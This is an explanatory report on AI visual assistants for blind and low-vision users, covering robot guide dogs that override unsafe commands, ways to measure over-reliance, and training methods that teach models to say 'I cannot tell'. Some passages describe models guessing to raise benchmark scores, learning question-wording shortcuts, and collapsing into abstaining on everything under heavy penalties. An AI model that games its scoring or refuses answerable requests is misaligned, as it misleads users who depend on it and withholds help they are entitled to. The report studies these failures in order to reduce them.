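A robot guide dog has to decide what to do when its user says "forward" and it detects a danger. *Do Looks Matter?* (2025), based on interviews and a survey of blind and low-vision people, recommends that the robot override commands when proceeding is unsafe, as a trained guide dog does, and then briefly explain why. A live dog can't tell its user whether it has stopped for a passing scooter or a hole in the pavement. With an explanation, the user would know whether to wait or find another way round.

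The same users may not want a robot that takes charge. Participants in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted comprehensive control, and valued simple commands such as directions even when the robot could navigate by itself. A robot could satisfy both wishes by refusing to step into danger but letting the user choose what to do instead.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a mathematical game between a person who gives commands and a robot that knows more about the hazards. If a safe path to the goal exists, the best strategies reach the goal, even though the robot disobeys some commands. If none exists, the robot still prevents harm. However, the game assumes that hazards never change, and its creators acknowledge that real guiding is different. On a street, a correct refusal can become wrong within seconds.

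The robot must also recognise what is dangerous for the person beside it. A low robot can walk under a branch that would hit its user in the face. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) describes a system that combines the robot's camera with one worn on the user's neck to avoid obstacles at body height. This addresses the weakness Hu and colleagues found in models that judged a route correctly for a robot but not for a blind pedestrian. If the neck camera fails, the robot should not continue just because its own camera shows a clear path.

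### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping partway through an action can be dangerous. A robot guide dog that stops halfway across a road leaves its user in traffic. A robot helping someone out of a chair can't just let go when its detector raises an alarm, and one lifting a pan of boiling water has to put it down somewhere.

KnowNo's guarantee counts a task as successful however long a person takes to answer the robot's question, but that delay matters when a robot and its user are crossing a road. A car 100 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, arrives in about seven seconds. If each kerb is four seconds away, the robot and its user have time to go on or turn back, but they can't wait ten seconds for a remote worker to reply, as a stationary robotaxi might.

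Partway through a crossing, a robot guiding a user has to compare the available actions instead of checking whether one of them is safe. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of a collision if they go on, 1% if they turn back and 5% if they stand still. None of these estimates would justify telling the user that the way is safe, but the robot should still lead them back. The robot therefore needs a different response to an alarm at each stage of a crossing, and the developer has to choose those responses in advance.

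If the road has an island in the middle, the robot can avoid some of these situations by crossing in two stages and stopping on the island to look again or ask.

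## How can over-reliance be measured?

A false all-clear injures someone only if they act on it. To estimate the harm, a developer therefore needs to know how often people follow the assistant when it is wrong. What people say about their trust is a poor guide to what they do, so asking them is the cheapest method but an unreliable one.

### Why trust ratings and accuracy are not enough

The mismatch between stated trust and behavior predates today's assistants. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatic picture captions. They warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and four were completely wrong. One woman said she trusted the captions only 50% and normally checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it. She then read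 a tweet with a photo of Hillary Clinton walking on stage. The caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick. The woman said she would probably have shared it as a photo of a skateboarder. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, participants tended to invent a story connecting the two instead of suspecting the caption.

In a larger online experiment, MacLeod and colleagues gave 100 blind and visually impaired people the same captions with different statements of confidence. The wording did not significantly change people's overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. But it did change their trust in individual captions that clashed with the tweet, so asking only about trust in general would have missed the effect.

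A single trust rating also combines very different tasks, so it doesn't show whether someone trusts an app to describe a sofa or to read a dose. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app's descriptions of photos scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 34.6% of its answers to follow-up questions about text and graphics contained invented details, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

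Satisfaction ratings can favour designs that lead to more over-reliance. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), which describes a touch-and-sound map for blind readers, cites an experiment in which users least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

### Counting the four outcomes

Suppose a researcher builds a mock bathroom and looks at 200 trials in which the assistant says the floor is dry. The assistant is right in 160 trials and wrong in 40. In each trial, the participant either follows the answer and walks in, or rejects it and stays out.

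| | Walks in | Stays out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (floor dry) | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Assistant wrong (floor wet) | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the participant follows, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the participant rejects, here 16 out of 160, or 10%. False warnings need a separate table, because following one only makes the participant wait.

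Other summaries of the same table look much better. The participant makes the right decision in 154 trials (77%), and only 30 of the 174 answers they follow (17%) are wrong. The second figure is low mainly because the assistant is usually right. Accuracy can also be higher for worse behaviour, since someone who walked in every time would be right in 80% of trials but would step onto all 40 wet floors.

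### Comparing the first decision with the final one

The over-reliance rate doesn't measure whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. A participant who already thought the floor was dry might have walked in anyway. Researchers can check for this by asking participants for a judgement before the assistant answers and comparing it with their final decision.

Suppose the participant listens for dripping, sweeps a cane across the threshold, and correctly judges 20 of the 40 wet floors to be wet. After hearing "dry", they change their mind about 10 of these and walk onto them. They also walk onto the other 20, which they had misjudged from the start. The assistant therefore caused 10 of the 30 mistakes and failed to prevent the other 20.

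Suppose they also misjudged 40 of the 160 dry floors as wet, and the assistant persuaded them to enter 24 of those. They rejected the assistant's correct answer on the other 16.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floors entered | 20 | 30 |
| Dry floors avoided | 40 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 77% |

The assistant makes this person more accurate but also causes them to walk onto 50% more wet floors. A developer who reported only the rise in accuracy would present a more dangerous outcome as an improvement.

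When the assistant estimates a quantity, such as the seconds until the next car arrives, researchers can measure how far a person shifts their own estimate towards the assistant's. Someone who first estimates six seconds, is told ten and settles on nine has shifted three-quarters of the way.

Asking people for a first judgement can change their behaviour, because it makes them listen and think before they hear the assistant's answer, whereas many real users would ask the assistant straight away. Researchers can avoid this problem by running some trials without the assistant and comparing the results, but they then learn only its average effect, not which decisions it changed.

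### Telling good answers from bad ones

A participant may have a high over-reliance rate because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or because they follow almost any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the participant an impression of how believable it is. Right answers seem more believable on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The participant follows any answer that seems more believable than some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′*, and the position of the cut-off is called *c*. If both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, then

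d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.75) = 1.28 − 0.67 ≈ 0.6

c = −½ × [z(0.90) + z(0.75)] ≈ −1.0

Here the participant follows a share of 0.90 of the right answers and 0.75 of the wrong ones, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on the normal curve.

A *d′* of zero means that right and wrong answers seem equally believable. At 0.6, a participant who heard one right and one wrong answer would find the right one more believable about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. A *c* of zero means no lean towards or against following the answers, so −1.0 is a strong lean towards following them.

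This lean toward accepting the answer suits low stakes. At the participant's cut-off, the odds that the answer is right are about 2.2 to 1, so they walk in with up to a 31% chance that the floor is wet. That would make sense if a slip were about twice as bad as staying out. The ratio used earlier was roughly that for opening the wrong tin of soup, but 100 for a wet floor.

Telling this person to be more careful would help less than it seems. If *d′* stays at 0.6 and they become cautious enough to follow only 10% of the wrong answers, they will also follow only 25% of the right ones. They would step onto four wet floors instead of 30, but they would also avoid 120 dry ones. If they could check the floor in a way that raised *d′* to 2, they could still follow 90% of the right answers while following only about 24% of the wrong ones.

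A fall in trust alone therefore doesn't show that a new design works, because people may have become more suspicious of everything. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* reports a more informative test, in which 15 blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in either a single AI description or a digest showing where nine descriptions disagreed. With the digest, their average reliability rating fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7. They correctly flagged 91 false or speculative claims instead of 18, while mistaken flags rose only from five to 13. This is evidence of better judgement as well as more suspicion, although nine descriptions also contain more errors to find than one. Calculating *d′* would also require the number of errors people missed and of sound claims they did not flag.

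### What changes when the assistant can abstain

Now suppose the assistant can say "I can't tell if the floor is dry". It does so for 24 of the 40 wet floors and 40 of the 160 dry ones, which leaves 16 wrong answers and 120 right ones. Suppose also that the participant walks in anyway after a quarter of these abstentions.

The middle column below shows the results if users treat the remaining answers as before. The last column shows the results if they follow more of the assistant's answers because they have come to trust it for admitting uncertainty.

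| | Always answers | Abstains, same trust | Abstains, more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials with an abstention | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Wrong answers followed | 30 of 40 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Over-reliance rate | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| Right answers rejected | 16 of 160 | 12 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Wet floors entered after an abstention | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All wet floors entered | 30 | 18 | 21 |
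| All dry floors avoided | 16 | 42 | 36 |

In the middle column, the over-reliance rate is unchanged, although the participant walks onto 12 fewer wet floors. In the last column, the rate rises to 94%, but the participant is still safer than with an assistant that always answers. The rate covers only answered trials, so it doesn't measure the benefit of withholding answers. It may also rise because the assistant has withheld its most obvious mistakes, leaving the ones that are hardest to spot.

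With abstention, the participant needlessly avoids more than twice as many dry floors as before. An assistant that always abstained would have no over-reliance rate, since it would give no answers to follow. A study should therefore report how often the assistant abstained on safe and on unsafe scenes, and count harmful actions across all 200 trials.

It also needs to record what people do after an abstention. If this participant had walked in after three-quarters of the abstentions instead of a quarter, they would have entered 18 wet floors after abstentions and 12 after wrong answers. The total would again be 30, so the abstentions would not have reduced it.

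### Which errors blind users catch

Blind users are often good at catching answers that make no sense. Participants interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues tested apps on things they already knew, so mistakes would stand out. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and realised it was naming brands the bar didn't sell. Others correct misread text without thinking, such as when an app reads "dot com" in a web address as "dot corn".

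Plausible errors are much harder to catch. An app told one participant that some paperwork was due on October 1st, when "10/01" meant January 10th. Cross-checking doesn't always help. One person got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and still didn't know what was in the room. Both "safe" and "not safe" are plausible answers about a floor or a road, so common sense is little help in catching a wrong one.

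In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how many of an app's mistakes its users catch. They sent 12 blind and low-vision people a phone with an app that could recognise 15 products, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants photographed each product at home and judged whether the app had named it correctly. They caught only half of the errors on average, and when they repeated the task they decided faster but did no better. According to *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, when blind and low-vision people believed a recogniser's answer, they were almost as certain if it was wrong as if it was right.

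People try to compensate by checking more when the stakes are high. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would always double-check an answer about medicine, and participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) turned to sighted people for help with medicine. Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), and these users drew on spatial memory, sounds and their mobility skills when the app fell short. These are self-reports, and people may not always check as they describe. The woman who would have shared the skateboarder caption also described a careful routine for checking.

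The largest survey has the same limitation. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Foundation for the Blind's survey of 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without, conducted between July and October 2025. A follow-up analysis, *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), reports that 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions said a mistake had hurt them or made life harder, compared with about 9% of sighted users.

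About half of the blind and low-vision group used AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted group, so they encountered more errors. That doesn't mean each answer is more likely to harm a blind person. But people can report only the mistakes they discover. One respondent asked an app for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That mistake was obvious, but the respondent might not have noticed or reported a wrong number of daily applications.

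Disabled users rated AI descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated AI captions for speech as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect caption errors more easily. The survey is weak evidence for this because only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users in the follow-up analysis were deaf or hard of hearing. Most of the others could compare the captions with what they heard, just as nondisabled users could.

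### How advice displaces "I don't know"

An assistant can also stop people from noticing that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five online experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

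In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI declined 3%. Consulting it was optional, and anyone who did received one of three incorrect answers that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, had produced earlier. The experiment used only text.

Access to the advice also made people less accurate and more confident. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

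Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded participants of these terms before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people without AI. People also rarely declined when the advice appeared automatically, as a spoken warning or description might.

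These results may not carry over fully to blind people at a kerb, who risk injury rather than 10 cents. The advice was always wrong, so the experiments also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, or whether they defer as much to an assistant that is usually right. Still, mobility teachers train students to notice when they can't judge the traffic, and students could come to rely on an assistant's confident answer instead.

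But people don't always defer to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in earlier research typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarises a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when told how good the adviser was. They lost the most by doing this when they had the best advisers. Under-reliance therefore needs measuring too, especially as assistants improve.

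### Testing physical actions safely

Film questions can't show whether someone will step off a kerb on an assistant's advice. Waiting for natural errors on real streets would be slow and dangerous, so researchers need to plant errors that are harmless to follow. The table outlines how this could work.

| Action | Safe substitute | Planted error | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | A low kerb in a hall, with traffic sounds from loudspeakers | "Nothing is coming" as a car approaches | Waiting time, step-off, and whether the person stops or turns back |
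| Entering a wet bathroom | A damp but non-slip mat, with a rail and a helper alongside | "The floor is dry" | Cane checks, and testing the floor with one foot |
| Taking a pill | Sealed bottles that the person sorts into trays without opening | The wrong name or dose | Feeling the bottle, asking again, or asking for a person |

On a real street, participants should have a mobility specialist beside them. They should stand back from the kerb and press a button to show when they would cross, as in the roundabout experiments by Guth and colleagues.

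Participants should first do the task without the assistant. If they can't hear the simulated car then, following a false all-clear doesn't mean they have stopped listening. The planted errors must also be plausible, because absurd ones would make people look more vigilant than they are. The assistant should be right about each scene for some participants and wrong for others, so that differences between scenes don't distort the result.

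*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) is a useful precedent. Its simulated AI gave the best suggestion in five of eight trials, a poorer one in two and the worst in one, and the order varied between participants. The researchers called the outputs "suggestions" and didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was or whether each decision was right.

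Errors that frequent would soon make people suspicious, though, and a good assistant would make far fewer. A researcher could instead give 40 people 50 trials each, with a single planted error somewhere in the second half. If 30 of the 40 people followed the error, the true over-reliance rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. If there were only 16 errors and people followed 12 of them, the range would be wider, at about 51% to 90%.

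A trial should continue until the person acts or gives up. When Hong and Kacorri's app returned "Don't know", participants turned the object or moved the camera and tried again. Someone who keeps asking may get a wrong answer from an assistant that correctly abstained at first.

Driver studies, such as the one by Merat and colleagues, also record when drivers look back at the road, when they touch the controls and how steadily they steer afterwards. Researchers can track the head and eye movements of pedestrians with some sight. For people who rely on hearing, researchers can measure how long the person takes to stop after a simulated car becomes audible. They can also pause the sound without warning and ask where the nearest vehicle was. Someone who can't answer may have stopped listening, even if they made the right decision.

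Laboratory studies don't reproduce the fear of a real road. Participants who know they can't be hurt may step out more readily, while those who expect a trick may be more careful than usual. Laboratory results are therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how many people will follow a false all-clear on the street.

### Repeating the test over time

A single session can miss complacency, the tendency to check less as trust grows. Someone may test every floor with a foot on the first day but stop after a month of correct answers. A study should therefore run for several weeks, plant errors both early and late, and include occasional trials without the assistant to check whether people's own skills have faded.

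Suppose the assistant is wrong once in 50 answers. In the first week, participants follow 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. By the eighth week, they follow 98% and 90%. Their *d′* has fallen from 1.3 to 0.8, and their lean towards following has grown. Someone who measured only accuracy would mistake this for successful learning, because correct decisions have risen from 89% to 96% as participants reject fewer right answers.

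Hong and Kacorri's participants became faster without catching more errors, but this was only their second attempt at one task. They also became less certain of the app's answers, partly because it gave inconsistent results for similar objects. Familiarity can therefore make people doubt an assistant more if its errors are easy to notice, but an assistant that makes rare, plausible mistakes is more dangerous.

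### The ethics of planting errors

Planting errors in an assistant's answers deliberately misleads people about something they may be unable to check. The justification is that users will otherwise meet the same errors in traffic or with their own medicines, where the errors could hurt them. This applies only to supervised studies, where researchers can make the errors harmless. Researchers should never send false answers to an app that participants use in daily life, because they can't control what someone will do with a wrong answer about a pill.

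Participants can give meaningful consent without knowing which answers are false. Researchers can tell them that some answers will be deliberately wrong, that nothing in the room can injure them, and that they can stop at any time. The warning about wrong answers may make people more careful, but it needn't ruin the experiment. MacLeod and colleagues gave a similar warning, and their participants still believed many of the wrong captions.

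Before participants leave, researchers should go through each planted error with them. MacLeod and colleagues ended their online experiment with a link to accurate descriptions, which people could ignore. An optional link is reasonable for pictures on Twitter, but not for someone who has just practised stepping off a kerb because an assistant said it was safe. That person might keep doing so after the study, so the session should end with a demonstration of how the assistant fails and some practice without it.

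In the conversation, the researchers should also explain that the participant didn't cause the errors. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* often blamed their own camera work or lighting when an app got something wrong. Without this explanation, a blind person could leave the study believing they had held the phone badly, when the researchers had chosen the wrong answer in advance. Blind people should help decide which errors are acceptable to plant, since sighted researchers may misjudge how dangerous and humiliating it is to be misled.

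## How are models trained to say "I cannot tell"?

### Why guessing pays

Developers usually compare language models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines give no credit for abstaining.

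*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how scoring models only on accuracy can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

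The traditional remedy is to deduct *k* points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *c*, answering then scores *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average. Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if

c > k / (1 + k)

The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty *k* is 1, 75% if *k* is 3, and 90% if *k* is 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) Partial credit for abstaining works the same way. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.9, and a wrong answer nothing, the model should again answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The penalty *k* corresponds to *H*/*D*, the ratio of harms that sets the threshold for certifying a crossing. A 99.99% threshold would require a penalty of 9,999 points.

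Scoring is one cause of guessing, and training on next-word prediction is another. Kalai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that a model trained only to predict the next word will invent isolated facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. What a rarely prescribed tablet looks like may be a similar kind of fact.

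### Telling the model about the penalty

Models may keep guessing even when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, which is the easiest deterrent to try. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time averages about −9 points per question, whereas abstaining every time would score 0.

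Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to the stakes. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose. Even so, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. The two results may differ because recognising an obscure date as unfamiliar is easier than noticing a mistake in one's own calculation. Neither experiment used images, but the vision tests described earlier had a related problem, since instructions to be careful often led models to withhold good answers too.

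### Fine-tuning on unanswerable examples

Another approach is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. R-Tuning (2024), an early version for text models, sorted questions by whether the model already answered them correctly, then trained it to express certainty about those it got right and doubt about those it got wrong. This teaches a model roughly which questions it can answer. Vision assistants pose a further problem, because the same question can be answerable from one photo but not from another.

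If the wording of training questions gives away when to abstain, a model can learn to rely on the wording and ignore the images. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AbstainEQA, their set of questions to household robots, and its accuracy at deciding whether to answer rose from 60% to 87%. When they repeated the training with randomised images, it reached 86%, and with no images it reached 87%. The model had learned which wordings usually go with abstention, and it gave identical replies to the same question about different homes. A robot trained this way would treat "Is the bathroom floor wet?" the same whether or not it had been in the bathroom.

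Zhang and colleagues got better results with the same model because their training scenes keep the room fixed and change what the camera can see.

| Test on new rooms | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Object partly or fully hidden: correct on answerable questions | 53.1% | 74.6% |
| Object fully hidden: abstained on unanswerable questions | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Clear view of two objects: correct about size | 15.9% | 79.4% |
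| Misleading view: correct about size | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| Misleading view: abstained | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| Misleading view: chose the object that looked larger | 58.6% | 0.0% |

With hidden objects, the model improved on both kinds of question, so it had not just become more reluctant to answer. With misleading views, it learned not to rely on appearances but still seldom worked out the true sizes. Even so, this is an improvement for someone who would otherwise act on a wrong answer.

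The percentages for misleading views are rough, because they could come from a test with as few as 29 questions. The new rooms came from the same generator as the training rooms, so the model may do worse on real streets.

The style of the training answers also affects how often a model abstains. He and Chen fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on four styles of reply. Trained on short answers without reasoning, it answered 98% of the answerable questions in their VAD-R test but abstained on only 28% of the unanswerable ones. When the short answers included reasoning, it answered 81% and abstained on 73%. With longer replies that explained what was missing, it answered 88% to 92% and abstained on 63% to 65%. These last three styles each led to correct decisions on 77% or 78% of questions, though they balanced answering and abstaining differently.

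### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own repeated attempts at a task, whereas fine-tuning trains it on example replies. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which again favours guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*k* for a wrong answer.

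Researchers trained a small text model on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%. The model then abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, which is evidence that it had learned to distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones.

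The gains were smaller on difficult maths problems, where they trained a different model:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | Almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 6.3% | About 6% | About 93% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

High penalties can also teach a model to stop answering. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, before its abstention rate fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. One likely reason is that the training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle. If all of them are abstentions, they all score 0, and the comparison does not push the model back toward answering.

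*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with a reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This work also used text rather than images.

Another kind of reward encourages a model to state its confidence accurately. A common version deducts (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *c*, the average deduction is

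(q − c)² + c(1 − c)

This is smallest when *q* equals *c*, so the model scores best by stating its confidence honestly. The developer can then set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of request. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on maths problems, a model trained to state its confidence did as well as one trained with the three-way reward when errors carried no penalty, but worse when they did.

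The same assistant must handle both soup tins and road crossings, so it needs more than one threshold for saying "I cannot tell". Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models they had trained for one penalty each.

### Why penalties cannot deliver 99.99%

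Suppose a model clears a certain kind of street scene and is wrong once in 1,000 times. If the penalty for an error is 9,999, answering scores about −9 on average, so the model should abstain. But in a batch of 100 such scenes, the model has a 90% chance of making no mistakes, and training then rewards it for answering. In the remaining batches, a single error brings the total score to about −9,900. The model would need many thousands of similar scenes before these rare, large penalties reliably outweighed the frequent small rewards.

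Confidence rewards have the opposite weakness, because they barely penalize a model for understating a very small risk. If a model has a 99.9% chance of being right but states 99.99%, the extra deduction averages 0.0009², less than a millionth of a point. Training would hardly teach it to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

Annotation errors also limit what a model can learn. When a human expert checked 100 of He and Chen's annotations, six were wrong. If an annotator labels an unsafe crossing as safe, training rewards the model for giving a false all-clear. If an annotator labels a safe crossing as unsafe, a model that correctly calls it safe receives a penalty equal to the reward for 9,999 correct answers.

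Smaller penalties are easier to learn from, but they let the model answer when it is less sure. With a penalty of 10, it needs to be only 91% sure. On the maths problems, 4.2% of its answers at that penalty were wrong, which is 420 times the 1 in 10,000 limit for a crossing. Training can make a model more selective, but the developer would still need roughly 30,000 error-free all-clears to show that it meets the limit.

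### Adding a separate selector

A developer can leave the model as it is and add a selector, a separate step that decides whether to release each answer. The simplest selector uses a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested another kind, in which a model writes two answers independently and then checks whether they agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise the system abstains.

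On SimpleQA, this selector reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the penalty, the selector improved all four models' scores at every penalty. But comparing answers reveals only errors that vary between attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted two chairs instead of three in all 100 attempts, so comparing two of its answers would not have revealed the mistake.

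A selector can also make the right decision but give the wrong reason. He and Chen used the detector based on first-word scores as a selector. If it predicts that a question is unanswerable, it starts the reply with a fixed apology ending in "because", and the model completes the sentence. With the 3B model, 81% of the decisions were right, but only 26% of the replies gave a correct answer or correctly explained what was missing, compared with 30% for the unmodified model.

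If the user's thumb covers the dose on a pill bottle and the assistant says glare is the problem, the user will tilt the bottle and take another photo, but the dose will still be hidden.

Mohamadi and colleagues use abstentions as a signal to try again. Asking the same model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy on the logic puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. They also passed unanswered puzzles on to progressively less cautious models, ending with one that had no penalty for errors. Retrying suits a puzzle because the question contains everything needed to solve it. At a kerb, retrying makes sense only with a new view. If a van hides the road, another attempt at the same photo adds no evidence and creates another chance of a false all-clear. If that chance is 2% each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear in five attempts is almost 10%.

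### Deciding before replying

Researchers He and Chen found that a model's hidden state often indicates that a question is unanswerable even while the model is inventing an answer. Their training method, Rep2Act, turns this signal into a decision that the model states in the first token of its reply, A for "answer" or U for "unanswerable". The model's reasoning and final response then follow from that decision.

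Two estimates determine the token. A small classifier reads the hidden states in the model's later layers and calculates a probability that the question is answerable. The model's ordinary output scores for the tokens A and U give a second probability. Rep2Act combines them:

P(A) = α × P(classifier) + (1 − α) × P(output)

For the 3B model, α is 0.5, so both count equally. The software inserts A if the result is at least 0.5 and U otherwise.

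The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has four parts:

- The language loss teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and reply in each training example.
- The classifier loss trains the small classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.
- The margin loss penalises a narrow decision. If U is correct, its output score must exceed that of A by at least 1. A lead of only 0.3 adds a loss of 0.7.
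- The contrast loss makes the reply depend on the token. Training measures how likely the correct reply is after the correct token, then swaps the token and measures again. If the swap doesn't make the correct reply sufficiently less likely, the model incurs a loss.

The contrast loss is necessary because a model can choose U and then answer anyway. Without the margin and contrast losses, 73% of the 3B model's decisions were correct. Adding only the margin loss raised this to 78%, but the share of replies that matched the chosen token fell from 96% to 89%. With both losses, 86% of decisions were correct and 99% of replies matched. He and Chen also tried training the hidden state directly, by pulling it towards the state the model has when asked to judge whether a question can be answered. That raised the share of correct decisions by less than one percentage point.

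For the 300 test questions, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | 3B model before training | With Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 20 of 150 | 129 of 150 |
| Correct decisions | 57% | 86% |
| Answers given without enough evidence | 130 of 280 (46%) | 21 of 151 (14%) |

This is a large improvement for a small model, and its scores on three standard vision tests fell by less than half a percentage point. But in a test where half the questions were unanswerable, one in seven of its answers still lacked enough evidence.

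The improvement mostly disappeared on other kinds of questions. Correct decisions rose from 53% to 57% on TUBench, which includes tables and geometry, and from 51% to 55% on UNK-VQA, whose creators altered ordinary photos and questions to make them unanswerable. The method seems to have taught the model to recognise the gaps found in VAD-R, such as details that are too small or hidden, rather than insufficient evidence in general. With a larger 7B model, the selector based on first-word scores made almost as many correct decisions as Rep2Act (87% against 88%), so Rep2Act's advantage there is mainly in explaining its decisions.

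### Steering a model without retraining it

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's hidden state while the model is running. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features tend to be active when the model abstains, and others when it answers.

To find the features associated with abstaining and with answering, Hasanov and colleagues made multiple-choice questions about photos and added "Unanswerable" as an option. They made some questions unanswerable by swapping the photo, asking about an absent object, adding a false assumption or removing the correct option. They kept only the cases that the model, LLaVA-1.6 7B, handled correctly, and selected the three features most closely associated with each behavior.

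When a new question arrives, Dr. No changes the hidden state *h* to

h + g × α × (a − b)

where *a* is the combined direction of the abstention features, *b* is that of the answering features, and α sets the maximum strength. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when the abstention features are already active, which reduces the push on questions that look answerable. Dr. No makes this change only while the model reads the question, not while it writes the reply.

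On UNK-VQA, steering improved the balance between answering and abstaining, but not by much:

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Best confidence-based selector | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without sparse features | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
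| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

The harmonic mean is high only if both of the other figures are high. Dr. No has the highest harmonic mean, but it leads the simpler form of steering by only half a point and still answers half of the unanswerable questions.

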